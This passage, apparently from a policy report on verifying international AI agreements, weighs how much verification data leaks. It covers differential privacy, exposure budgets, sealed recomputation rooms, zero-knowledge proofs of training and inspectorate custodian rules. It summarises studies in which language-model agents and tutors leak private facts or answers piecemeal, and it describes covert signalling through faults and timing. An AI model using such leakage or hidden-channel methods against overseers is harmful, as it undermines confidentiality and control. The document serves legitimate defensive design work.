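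Nobody could ask about every possible group drawn from 1,000 people, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. But Dinur and Nissim also found an attack in which the number of questions grows only polynomially with the number of people. It works if the errors are small compared with the square root of the number of people, which is about 32 here. Observers of an AI agreement would not get to choose the groups, but weekly headcounts broken down by site, division and grade would give them many overlapping groups. In a simple case, two reports are enough. If the number of people cleared for a project falls from 40 to 39 in the week that one engineer publicly leaves the company, and no one else has come or gone, the engineer was cleared.

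### Where the noise has to be too large

Differential privacy suits data about many people, each of whom has little effect on the result. A developer could use it to publish staff numbers by division, and a cloud company could use it to report how many customers trained models at a site. It protects groups less well than individuals. If 20 people move together, an ε of 0.1 for each person becomes 2 for the group, so a rival might still notice that a developer had set up a new team.

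Differential privacy fits poorly when the secret belongs to the whole facility, as the batch size of a training run does, rather than to one record among thousands. Hiding the batch size would mean making the reports look much the same whatever the facility did. At ε = 0.1, hiding the difference between the invented run's load of 138 megawatts and a load twice as large would require noise with a scale of 1,380 megawatts, ten times the load itself.

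The same conflict arises with verdicts. Suppose compliant sites fail by mistake 1% of the time. If the whole facility is the protected record, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a site that breaks the rules can fail at most 1.1% of the time. Catching 90% of violators at the same false-alarm rate would require an ε of at least 4.5, so a single report would use up more than the advanced total for a year of headcounts.

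The parties could narrow the promise and require only that two compliant facilities with different batch sizes produce similar reports. The verifier would still be able to distinguish compliance from cheating. But someone has to know how strongly batch size affects each measurement, and for a working multi-chip site, those estimates still come largely from simulation. The verifier also needs proof that the noise is truly random, since a prover that can choose the noise can use it to hide a violation.

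### Giving the whole package to a test team

For secrets of this kind, the parties can run an adversarial test in which a team receives everything an observer would and tries to reconstruct named secrets. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful model from another field, studying AI research agents that combine a company's private documents with web searches. An adversary, also a language model, sees only the search queries and tries to work out what is in the documents.

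In one example, an agent searches twice for the 2020 traffic growth of a grocer called Lee's Market, then finds the answer, 15%, in a private document. Its next question is about a different subject but includes the figure 15%, so the agent puts that number in a third search. No single query reveals the company's growth, but the adversary can infer it from the sequence.

Gurung and colleagues prepared the private facts in advance as questions with answers and scored three kinds of leak. The adversary could guess what the agent was researching, answer a private question when asked, or state a true private claim unprompted. They consider the third kind the most serious. Prompted answers slightly overstate the danger, because the adversary learns from the question where to look. On their 1,001 tasks, one small model leaked private information 34.0% of the time. Training it to avoid leaks cut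 this to 6.5% and improved its answers, while training for good answers alone made the leaks worse.

A test for an AI agreement could borrow most of this design:

1. The prover writes down the secrets and their true values, and a custodian seals the list before the test starts. The facilities should be invented, or old ones whose secrets no longer matter. A published run such as Apertus would not do, because the team could look up the answers.
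2. The organisers divide analysts at random into two groups with the same time, software and computing power. The baseline group gets only public data up to a stated date. The package group gets the same data plus every verdict, reading, declaration, delivery time and gap in the record.
3. Both groups first write down whatever they believe they have discovered. Only then do they see the list of questions.
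4. For each question, the analysts give a probability for every possible answer instead of a single guess.
5. The organisers repeat the test with one measure removed at a time, to find out which records the successful inferences depended on.

The score for an answer can be the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the analysts gave to the truth. For example, if the batch size could fall in any of eight ranges, and the baseline group gives the correct range a probability of 1/8 while the package group gives it 1/2, the package has added two bits. Analysts who become confident in a wrong answer lose points, so they have no incentive to bluff. The organisers should report the worst case along with the average, because a gain of three bits at one facility and none at nine others averages only 0.3 bits, even though one prover has lost the secret entirely.

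Without the baseline group, the organisers might blame the package for something that a good analyst could have guessed from public data.

The scoring also needs checking. *RedacBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems remove secrets from documents, uses a language model to judge whether a reader could still infer each of 8,053 statements. The researchers measured the judge's mistakes on two kinds of text: originals, where it missed 1.45% of the true statements, and versions with the evidence removed. A verification test could also include a few packages with the relevant records taken out. If the package group still appeared to beat the baseline group on those, something would be wrong with the scoring or with how the organisers had formed the groups.

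### Why a failed attack proves little

If a team reconstructs a secret, anyone with the sealed list can confirm that the package is unsafe, but a failed attempt shows only that the team's methods didn't work in the time it had. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how much a limited search can miss. They planted secrets in language models and tried all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set. In 30 cases, at least one prompt made the model reveal its secret. An auditor who tried only 256 of the prompts, chosen at random, would be expected to miss every leak in 41% of those cases.

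Testing a sample of prompts is least likely to catch rare leaks. An auditor who tries one prompt in 16 will miss a single leaking prompt 94% of the time. Feng and Stiller also prove that certifying that no prompt leaks is, in general, among the hardest problems in a class for which nobody knows a fast method, although checking a leak that somebody has found is easy. Some restricted kinds of model allow fast certification.

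It is even harder to certify that attacks on verification data will fail, because no one can list every way of analysing a package as they could list 4,096 prompts. If a team fails on 30 test facilities, the organisers can still say with 95% confidence that it would succeed on no more than about 10% of similar ones. But this applies only to that team with the tools it used. A foreign intelligence service may have better tools, or it can keep the data and analyse it when it gets them.

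Few people have tried to measure leakage from verification itself. Daley points to recent work on minimal disclosure that gives a method for measuring and reducing leakage in six bounded verification tasks. This is encouraging because it suggests that designers can test for leakage and improve on the results. But Daley notes that the work doesn't show whether a whole inspection regime could separate evidence of compliance from secrets when the observer is a state. Adding up good results on six separate tasks would also repeat the mistake of adding up single scores. Daley therefore wants tests that include repeated queries and data from several sources.

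### Writing a budget into an agreement

An exposure budget is a limit that the parties agree in advance, together with a ledger of what each release has used. No single unit works for every secret. A clause could set a different kind of limit for each type, as in this illustration with invented numbers:

| Secret | Yearly limit | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | 1 million bits from all sites | Every output, including timing, gaps and fault reports |
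| Whether a named person works at a site | Total ε of 1, with δ of 10⁻⁶ | Every statistic calculated from staff records |
| Batch size, utilisation and other facts about a run | Average gain of 1 bit over the baseline group, and no more than 2 bits at any test facility | The whole package, retested whenever a measure is added |

The ledger has to cover the whole life of the agreement, because disclosures can add up across sessions. *Leaks by Installments* (Muttineni, Narayan and David, 2026) examines this problem in AI tutoring, where students can get a tutor to reveal an answer piece by piece over several sessions. The paper's ledger records what the tutor has disclosed and computes which further steps the student could now derive. It blocks a reply if those steps include the final answer or exceed a set share of the solution.

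In a simulation with a limit of 25% of the steps, students who split up their requests got the answer 13.6% of the time. When the record was reset each session, they got it 33.2% of the time, and tightening the limit then made almost no difference. Weaker students who were working honestly finished only 85.9% of their problems under the 25% limit, compared with 94.0% under a 50% limit. A strict exposure budget would probably obstruct honest verification in a similar way.

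The results with real language models were mixed. Against split requests, the ledger did no better than a record that restarted each session. Muttineni and colleagues suggest that their four-step problems were too short for a difference to appear. The ledger did help against students who asked for a worked solution to the same problem with different numbers, cutting their success rate from 58% to 8% with one tutor and from 100% to 18% with the other. Students can learn the method from such a solution even though it contains none of the original numbers. The equivalent in an AI agreement would be a labelled power trace from one site that an observer could use to learn how to read the traces from all the others. A ledger kept separately for each site would miss this.

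Investigations need their own share of the budget. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for checking AI data centres, argues that the two sides must agree on a procedure for disclosing more, step by step, until they can attribute an anomaly to technical error or malice. These steps can reveal far more than the routine reports. At the 1% failure rate assumed earlier, ten compliant sites would produce about five false alarms a year. If the verifier responded to one by requesting an hour of the fast power trace, that hour would contain 864,000 bits, more than 1,600 times the ceiling for a year of verdicts. Reducing false alarms may therefore protect the prover more than refining the verdicts would.

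A reserve for investigations also prevents a state that wants to cheat from letting routine reports use up the disclosure budget and then using that as an excuse not to explain a failed check. The clause could state that an unexplained failure remains an open compliance question even after the budget is used up, and that the parties must then either approve more disclosure or accept the consequences set out in the agreement.

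The parties must also decide when to reset the ledger to zero. A yearly reset makes sense for a secret that goes out of date, such as the batch size of a model that its developer has since replaced. For the location of a military site or the identity of an engineer, the limit has to cover all releases to date, as in the five-year row of the composition table, because observers keep what they learned in earlier years. The test results also go out of date, as marginal scores do, so the agreement should specify when to repeat the test.

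## Releasing verdicts instead of measurements

An exposure budget works only if the verifier can reach a conclusion from very little data. A verdict is small enough, but the verifier must also know that it is based on genuine evidence, which the prover wants to keep secret. Several research groups propose a sealed system that examines the detailed records and releases only the verdict.

### One design from end to end

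Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in June 2026, describes such a system for two states that distrust each other's hardware. It builds on the network taps described earlier. Suppose a user sends a question to a language model at a monitored site:

1. The tap copies the question and the reply as they pass, along with everything else on the line, and hashes the traffic without interpreting it.
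2. The prover and the verifier both receive the hashes. The prover keeps the original traffic and writes a list of what each stretch of it was. The prover can't alter the traffic after this, because altered traffic would no longer match its hash.
3. At any later date, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice to a sealed room inside the prover's data centre, over a link that carries signals in only one direction.
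4. The prover supplies the original traffic for those hashes, with the model and the settings needed to repeat the work.
5. Separate machines trusted by the prover, the verifier and a third party each check the traffic against the hashes, run the model again and test whether the work followed the rules.
6. If the machines agree, a short result goes to both sides. For a pass, it may be no more than a list of the hashes checked.

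Sampling reduces the number of records the verifier has to check. If a fraction p of the records is false, n random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. After 3,000 clean checks, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false, whether the site handled a million requests or ten billion. Rare violations are much harder to find by sampling. A single forbidden request among a million would have a 0.3% chance of being in a sample of 3,000.

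Repeating the work exactly is difficult because AI chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding. Baker and colleagues warn that a verifier may therefore fail to reproduce even an honest prover's work. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested two widely used programs for running language models. Their outputs were identical to the last bit as long as the chip type, the software, the number format, the division of work among chips and the number of requests processed together stayed the same. The only exceptions came from certain routines for models stored in whole-number formats. Cankaya also wrote software that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, and tested it mostly on separate parts of one four-billion-parameter model.

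Exact repetition should cause fewer false alarms, and so give fewer reasons to open more records. The prover has to log the settings, but the log can stay in the sealed room. If the prover copied the log into a list the verifier could read, the settings would become new disclosures.

### Who has to trust which part

Each side relies on its own machines and checks what the other side's machines send, so neither has to trust a chip that the other relies on. Cankaya thinks it is close to impossible to build a processor that both sides could trust, because researchers in nuclear arms control tried for three decades and succeeded only with very simple circuits.

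| Component | Who relies on it | How the sides guard against abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Optical splitters and one-way links | Both | Both inspect them, which is feasible because they contain no logic |
| Network taps | Verifier | The prover recomputes the hashes to confirm that the taps sent nothing else |
| Gateway that re-sends outgoing messages | Prover | The verifier's device compares what it sent with what the gateway passed on |
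| Each side's checking machines | Their owner | No result leaves until all the machines agree |
| Fast AI chips that repeat the work | Neither | A simple device gives them the inputs but withholds the expected answer |
| Guards, cameras and sensors | Both | Inspectors from different backgrounds watch each other |

The verifier's machine could hide a message in the timing or colour of its light signals. To prevent this, the gateway converts the light to an electrical signal and back, which removes any hidden modulation, and it can send the result at a fixed or random time. The device that withholds the expected answer prevents a compromised chip from returning the right answer without doing the work.

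The sealed room poses the greatest danger to the prover because the verifier's programmable machines handle model weights and customer data there. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. The room might need only three server racks, so guarding it closely is more practical than guarding a whole data centre to the same standard. But a room at every site would mean many rooms to guard, and sharing one among several sites would require moving secret data between locations.

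### Three ways to recompute in secret

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 ICML paper, proposes a looser test than an exact match. The verifier picks an output at random, and the prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. The better the prediction, the less room there is in the output to smuggle out the results of undeclared work. The paper presents three ways to do the recomputation confidentially, which differ in whose machines have access to the secrets and in the risks each side faces.

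| Method | Machines that see the secrets | Main worry for the prover | Main worry for the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prover recomputes inside an enclosure that the verifier controls | The prover's | Hidden sensors in the enclosure | Machines rigged to produce the expected answer |
| The verifier recomputes inside an enclosure that the prover controls | The verifier's | Machines that store secrets or smuggle them out | Tampering, or suppression of unwelcome results |
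| The prover supplies a zero-knowledge proof | The prover's | A flaw in the proof system that leaks secrets | A flaw that lets a false claim pass |

A prover most worried about theft should prefer the verifier-controlled enclosure to the prover-controlled one, because no foreign processor handles its weights. A verifier worried about fraud prefers the prover-controlled enclosure. The MIRI design is closest to the prover-controlled enclosure, but it adds machines trusted by the prover and a third party so no single machine decides the result. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for a sealed room but requires far more computation.

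### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that the prover knows some secret inputs, w, for which a public calculation C gives a stated result:

> C(x, w) = y

Here x is the public inputs and y is the result. The proof reveals nothing about w beyond what x and y already imply. For a training run, w could be the code, data and weights, x could be their published hashes and a limit on operations, and y could be a pass.

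C is public, so ordinary proofs of this kind may not hide how a developer trains its models. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the public checking procedure essentially encodes the training process, which is often a trade secret.

The other objection has been cost. Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a training run would add about 500,000 times the cost of the run. Yonadav Shavit wrote in 2023 that such techniques could not efficiently handle long sequences of updates to billion-parameter models. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued that these judgements were right about existing methods but not about zero-knowledge proofs in general. Existing systems handle models of up to about 13 billion parameters, and they prove a simplified version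 of the arithmetic instead of the rounded arithmetic that chips perform.

Their design avoids proving the whole run:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers its training specification, its data and the model's starting weights.
2. At every step, it publishes hashes of selected intermediate results, while taps hash the traffic between servers.
3. An auditor picks a step and some random positions in its results.
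4. The developer repeats the step on its own chips. It then proves that the numbers at those positions follow from the specification and match the published hashes.

Checking only sampled positions cuts the proof work for a step by a factor of about 82,000. With 4,605 sampled positions, an auditor has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing a change that affects 1% of a table of results. The specification is one of the secret inputs, so the auditor sees only its hash. Each proof carries a running total of operations and fails if the total exceeds the computing limit.

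Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the cost for a $100 million training run on the scale of Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters.

| Item | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the training exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight chips |
| Hashing intermediate results | $0.5–1.5 million | Estimate from early versions of the software |
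| A mix of about 10,600 audits, mostly small | $0.33 million | Calculated, not run |
| Proof of one complete training step (ten are in the mix above) | $14,000, or 7 hours on 1,024 chips | Calculated, not run |

The total is roughly 2% to 10% of the training budget. They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, by mid-2029.

This is a serious answer to the objection about cost, but its most important part is untested. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the stage that calculates weight changes for a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this their highest-risk milestone and say that failure would require a new protocol. The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training spread over several sites, although they acknowledge that the first two are increasingly important to leading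 models. It still relies on samples, so if an auditor checked 1,000 of 100,000 steps, a single altered step would escape detection 99% of the time. The earlier judgements are therefore still correct about what a verifier could use today, but are a poor guide to the options in 2030.

Proofs for everyday use of a model are closer to being practical. One existing system took 803 seconds on a single A100 chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Cankaya calculates that at that rate, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of a 200,000-chip fleet's work had broken the rules.

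### Combining the records inside the system

A sealed system could take the chip count and the power record from the opening example, do the analyst's multiplication itself and release only whether the run stayed below the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. An observer who already believed that the run lay between 10²² and 10²⁴ would learn nothing about its size from a pass. The observer would see neither the chip count nor the power record, and so could not combine them to work out the run's size.

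Scher and Thiergart note that a single trusted data centre could repeat a declared job and confirm the model's architecture or its reported test scores, releasing only short answers. If the agreement requires only confirmation that every condition holds, the system can combine these answers into one pass-or-fail result. The data centre could also repeat declared work to measure how much energy it uses, without showing anyone the code. This measurement would tighten the limit on how much computing could be hidden.

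Designers can also choose a question that takes less detail to answer. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, another ICML 2026 paper, proposes checking for a property that ordinary use of a model naturally has and that, it argues, frontier training cannot have. A site could then show that it had done no frontier training without revealing confidential details of its actual work.

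Releasing a verdict protects information only if the verdict replaces the measurements behind it, such as the power record and the chip count. The verifier will probably still need some form of chip inventory to know which machines the system should cover. A sealed system also gathers all the measurements in one place, so a single breach could expose all of them.

### What verdicts still reveal

A rule tailored to one prover can reveal that prover's secrets, as with the site-specific power limit discussed earlier. The same would happen in the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues if a developer set its public limit on operations just above its planned total. Checking against several limits also reveals more than checking against one. If a verifier could choose a new threshold after each answer, seven yes-or-no answers would narrow a hundredfold range to one whose ends differ by about 4%.

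Cankaya wants the sealed room to run new screening programs on old records, because a cheat can't predict what future software will detect. But each new program's verdict can reveal more about the prover's secrets. Both sides could insist on approving each program first, although that would give a cheat some warning of what the program looks for.

The published hashes can reveal the pace of the work. The zero-knowledge design adds an entry to a public record at every training step, so an observer could learn the iteration cadence by timing the entries, without a power meter. The record also shows the number of steps and layers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard revealing the layer count and the model's rough scale as acceptable because regulators would already have them. The cadence is more worrying because an observer needs it to calculate the batch size. In the MIRI design, if each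 hash covers a fixed amount of traffic, the number of hashes per hour shows how busy the site is.

Failures can leak information. The verifier's machine might be designed to malfunction whenever the batch size exceeded 10 million tokens, so the missing verdict would reveal that the batch was that large. Cankaya counts this as one bit per fault and proposes an agreed limit on faults. The limit would have to be very low, because the date of a fault carries information too. A machine allowed up to two faults in 52 weekly checks can produce 1,379 different patterns, enough to encode more than ten bits.

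Accidental faults are also common. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run of the size they studied would have between 100 and 1,000 silent hardware errors, each of which, taken alone, looks the same as deliberate tampering. An audit that encountered one could trigger an investigation, which would require fuller disclosure. An aborted check may also reveal that the site had lost its records.

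Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues claim the guarantee of secrecy only for proofs produced one after another within an audit session, not for many proofs running at once, which an agreement covering several sites would probably require.

### How a series of passes reveals a schedule

Suppose the 1,000-chip site must declare every training run above 10²² operations and receives a verdict on the day each run ends. An observer sees only these results:

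| Date | Verdict | Days since the last verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Pass | – |
| 7 May | Pass | 2 |
| 9 May | Pass | 2 |
| 11 May | Pass | 2 |
| 31 May | Pass | 20 |
| 2 June | Pass | 2 |
| 4 June | Pass | 2 |

Every verdict is the same, but the delivery dates suggest a series of two-day trials, a 20-day main run that began on 11 May, and new trials as soon as it finished. An observer who knows the chip count and assumes 40% utilisation can estimate that each trial used about 7 × 10²² operations and the main run about 7 × 10²³. The dates therefore reveal the running time, which the sealed system did not disclose, and the pace of the developer's experiments.

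The observer could be wrong, because the site may have been idle for part of the 20 days or used them for runs too small to declare. A power record or a product launch in June would help settle the question.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to issue verdicts at fixed times, whether or not any run has taken place. If each Monday's verdict covered all the work of the previous week, including unfinished runs, the site above would show a pass every week, and the timing of the verdicts would no longer reveal its schedule of runs.

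Reporting on a fixed schedule delays the discovery of violations. At the assumed speed, the site needs about 29 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a weekly verdict would leave time to intervene, but a monthly one might arrive after a violator had finished. A site with 10,000 chips would need only three days. If each site's reporting period matched its speed, the period would reveal the site's approximate size. All sites could report daily instead, but for ten sites that would raise the maximum yearly output from 520 bits with weekly reports to 3,650.

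Another option is to report failures immediately and passes on a fixed schedule. The verifier could then react quickly to failures, and an honest prover would reveal the timing of its work only when a check failed.

Batching combines many results into one verdict. A single weekly verdict for ten sites would reduce the yearly ceiling from 520 bits to 52, but a failure would not show which site was responsible. If each site had a 1% chance of failing by mistake each week, the combined verdict would fail by mistake in almost 10% of weeks, or about five times a year. Separate verdicts would produce roughly as many false alarms, but each would put only one site under suspicion instead of all ten.

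Batching could also protect the public record of training steps. Publishing one combined hash a day would hide the cadence of the steps, though not their total number. It would also give a dishonest developer up to a day to invent a false record, so the auditor would have to choose its samples after the developer had published the hash. If the number of declared runs is sensitive, the prover could submit the same number of proofs every month, using dummy proofs to make up the difference. At $14,000 for a proof of a complete step, ten dummies would cost $140,000.

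Aborted checks require a strict rule. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest dividing a long run into fixed periods with deadlines and treating any late or missing proof as a failure. The auditor never draws a replacement sample, because a cheating developer could otherwise abandon every check it was about to fail. But a developer whose storage broke down would have to explain itself as if it had cheated.

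If a fault occurs in the sealed room, the machines could repeat the check before the reporting deadline, so outsiders would never see a brief malfunction. The parties could also accept any verdict that two of the three machines agree on. The verifier's machine could then no longer send a signal by blocking a result, but the prover and the third party could together outvote the verifier.

### Readiness in late 2026

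No one has yet fully tested any of these designs at a working data centre. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, concludes that many of the approaches are not ready for use at scale. Its most encouraging finding is that one narrow task, proving which version of a model is running, appears feasible with current methods. The security features built into today's chips could help with smaller models, but they typically can't handle the largest ones, and they require trust in the manufacturer.

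The network taps are probably the closest to being ready for use. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. A version for a treaty would still need a tamper-resistant component that removes hidden signals from network traffic, and nobody has built one in the form the MIRI design requires. Monitoring training is also harder than monitoring everyday use, because the taps must either enclose a much larger group of machines or handle far more data. Cankaya and colleagues therefore leave open how large each monitored group should be.

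*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that measures such as recomputing outputs might take about a year to put in place. An agreement that took effect sooner would have to let some people see the raw records.

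## Deciding who may hold, keep and combine the data

People who see raw records can also combine them. An analyst with the chip inventory, a fast power trace and a good guess at the model's size could estimate the batch size of the invented run. Three analysts who each had only one of these items would have to share them to make the same estimate. An agreement can therefore reduce this risk without collecting less data, by controlling which records the same person can see.

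### Separate custodians and joint queries

A custodian is an office that stores one kind of record and answers questions about it. The formulas for a training run show which records should have different custodians. Batch size depends on both the chip count, which is in the inventory, and the iteration cadence, which fast power readings reveal. The custodian of the inventory should therefore not also keep those readings. Separating the inventory from the shipment records would achieve much less, because the two contain largely the same information.

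Splitting the data among several offices gives a thief more places to steal from but leaves less in each. Suppose each office has an independent 5% chance of having its records stolen in a given year. If one office keeps everything, the chance that the full set is stolen is 5%. If three offices each keep a different part, the chance that at least one part is stolen rises to 14%, but the chance that all three are stolen falls to 1 in 8,000. The protection depends on the offices having separate computer networks and administrators, since a single break-in could otherwise expose the records of all three.

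The verifier still has to compare records, but it can often do so without combining them. To check whether a site's power use fits its declared chips, the inventory office could calculate the expected peak, about 138 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, and send that figure to the power office. The power office would say only whether its readings match the figure to within 10%. It would learn almost nothing from the figure, because its readings already show the peak.

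A log should record every joint query like this, including who asked, when, which records were involved, the compliance question and the answer. A reviewer who works for none of the custodians can then look for questions repeated with different thresholds and count the whole series against the exposure budget. The log reveals misuse only after it happens, so a query that would supply the last missing number in a formula should need a second person's approval before it runs. The log also needs protection, because it shows which sites the verifier suspects.

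Even a perfect log covers only the queries that people make through the system. An inspector who moves from the inventory office to the power office still remembers the chip counts. The body therefore needs to know everything each person has read, as well as what they can open today.

### How nuclear and chemical inspectors protect secrets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have both had to write rules for handling confidential data. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)* is the model for inspection agreements under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its paragraph 5 obliges the agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* is part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a longer policy by the OPCW (2017) gives the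 details.

| Question | IAEA model agreement | OPCW annex and policy |
|---|---|---|
| How much may inspectors ask for? | The minimum they need for their duties | The minimum they need for their duties |
| Which staff may see it? | Those whose duties require it | Those whose duties require it, after 30 days' notice to the state concerned |
| What do other governments receive? | Specific information only through the Board of Governors; published summaries if the states concerned agree | Declarations and general reports on results, as a matter of routine |
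| Where can the most sensitive papers stay? | On the inspected state's premises | Under lock and key at the inspected facility |
| Is there a rule on combined information? | Not in the general provisions | Not in the annex, but the policy has one |

Under the OPCW's policy, a document that staff compile from other documents must normally have at least the classification of its most sensitive source, and a higher one if the synthesis or analysis reveals something more sensitive. Two declarations at the lowest of the OPCW's three levels could therefore produce a report at the highest.

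This rule does guard against the mosaic effect, but it applies only once somebody has written the document. The policy does not require staff to get approval before combining two files, or require a check of what the files one person holds would reveal together. Its other rules would make such a check fairly easy. The OPCW records who opens each confidential file and when, audits access to its computer files, and keeps a register of the staff who regularly see information about each state. An AI inspectorate could search similar records for anyone who had read both the inventory and the power trace of the same site.

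The OPCW also stores records under codes so that a reader can't tell directly which facility they describe. Codes would give a large AI site little protection. If one coded file lists 100,000 H100s and another shows a power peak of 138 megawatts, an observer can match them by size. A group of similar small sites would be much harder to tell apart.

A draft IAEA guide (2025) for governments and companies that protect nuclear sites warns that a collection of harmless items can become sensitive if the connections between them give an adversary useful context. It suggests that an organisation may then treat the individual items as sensitive too, and adds that the person assessing an item may not see how an adversary could use it. An earlier draft, *Information Security for Nuclear Security* (2024), notes that people can sometimes infer the missing context once they have enough information. However,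 the general provisions of the model agreement for inspectors still treat information one item at a time.

### Why stored data become more revealing

A sample that chemical inspectors take from a factory can show whether a banned chemical is present, but further analysis might also reveal secrets of the manufacturing process. OPCW rules therefore provide for laboratories to destroy samples or return them. A stored power trace can also reveal more than inspectors need, but anyone who copies it can keep analysing it indefinitely, using newer AI as it becomes available.

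Research on personal privacy gives some idea of what AI can already infer from scattered material. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested how well AI models could infer 12 private facts about people from synthetic social media posts, first from text alone and then with images. On a scale of 0 to 100, the best scores were 78.39 for occupation and 64.50 for hobbies, but no model reached 6 for income. The study attributes the difference to how often people hint at each fact in their posts.

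Even simple software can pick up some hints about who wrote a text. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) converted Reddit comments into lists of numbers and trained basic classifiers on them. The classifiers often beat a naive guess at the writer's personality type, country or gender, although the results varied with the subject of the comments. Agarwalla and Sayer infer that larger language models may detect more, which is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

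Disguising the data can help against a known model. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) tested a defence on real Reddit posts. The defence cut open-source models' accuracy at inferring personal attributes to below 5%, but the researchers could use only one part of it against closed models. A prover's task would be harder still, because it would have to disguise its records from a rival's secret model or from a model not yet built.

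None of these experiments used shipment records or power traces. Studies of this kind are rare even for personal data, making up only 5.8% of the published work reviewed in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025). The evidence that stronger AI will extract more from verification data is therefore indirect. It is still a good reason for caution, because a party can't take back a record after learning that it reveals more than it seemed to.

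### Setting retention limits

Retention limits also make separate custodians more effective. In the example with three offices, suppose that each keeps all its records for ten years. A thief can then rob them in different years and still collect the full set, and the chance of this happening over the decade is about 6.5%. If each office deletes its records at the end of every year, the thief must rob all three within the same year, and the chance over the decade falls to about 0.12%. The real benefit would be smaller because some records change slowly. For example, an inventory stolen last year would still help an observer interpret this year's power trace.

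OPCW inspectors may not seek, record or keep information unrelated to the convention. If they collect some by accident, they must return it or destroy it under the inspected state's supervision. The OPCW's policy is less strict about relevant information, with rules for secure destruction but no general deadline. A document stays classified indefinitely unless somebody changes its classification or the state that supplied it set an end date, but classification does not prevent someone who steals an old file from reading it.

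An AI agreement could set a deletion date for each kind of record, but the date has to leave enough time to catch a violation. The 1,000-chip site in the earlier example needs about 29 days to reach the draft treaty's limit, so a verifier that deleted its power readings after a week could never examine a whole illegal run. The verifier may also want to keep old records so it can search them later with better software, for the same reason a spy would.

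One compromise is to leave the original records with the prover and let the verifier keep only their hashes, as in the network-tap design. The nuclear and chemical inspectorates do something similar when they leave sensitive papers at the site. If the prover could not produce an original years later, the verifier would have to treat that as a failed check.

### Approving requests for new data

Before a verifier requests data that the original package did not include, it should have to state the compliance question, the exact data, how often it needs them, which office will store them and when that office will delete them. Someone outside the requesting office can then work out what the new data would add to the records the verifier already holds. The OPCW offers a partial model, since it must specify the information it needs as precisely as possible. Its agreements for individual facilities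 also cover access to records, the use of instruments and on-site storage.

A state whose approval is required can obstruct an investigation by withholding it. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the technical body chooses the verification methods, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Either could use the veto to protect its secrets or, just as easily, to hide its cheating. Existing agreements contain two safeguards worth copying. The IAEA Board can call for urgent action by a state without waiting for a dispute to be settled, and the OPCW's policy forbids states to use confidentiality to conceal a violation. An AI agreement could let urgent requests go ahead at once, with reviewers checking within a few days what information was exposed and anything they found unnecessary being deleted.

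### Passing on everything or only the findings

The draft by Scher and colleagues does little to keep the data from the governments most likely to exploit them. Its technical body must give the United States and China, unfiltered, everything it receives or generates, including declarations, monitoring data, inspection results and registers. Each country then runs its own verification effort, which builds on its intelligence services. The technical body has separate divisions for tracking chips, checking their use and controlling research, but the article that creates them does not stop one division from reading another's files.

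A compartmented body would instead keep the records in separate offices and tell governments only its conclusions, for example that a site's power use did not fit its declared chips. Similarly, the IAEA's technical conclusions give the amount of nuclear material unaccounted for in each accounting area over a given period, and the accuracy of that figure.

The main argument for passing on everything is that governments will trust their own analysis more than someone else's. Scher and colleagues believe that the United States and China will each insist on doing their own, and that several independent checks are safer than one. The two governments would also want the evidence because they may not be able to get more through an inspection. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice, requires consensus on an Executive Council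 whose first members are the United States and China. Either could therefore refuse an inspection of its own territory, and the other would have to decide what to do with the evidence it already had. The draft allows responses as severe as military action, so a government would be reluctant to decide from a one-line finding.

National analysts with access to the chip register might also notice things that the technical body would miss, such as an unexplained building in a satellite photograph that is missing from the register. But governments can also send their intelligence to the inspectorate, which can make the comparison itself. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA has used intelligence from member states in this way, including in the cases of Iran's undeclared enrichment and North Korea's undeclared plutonium.

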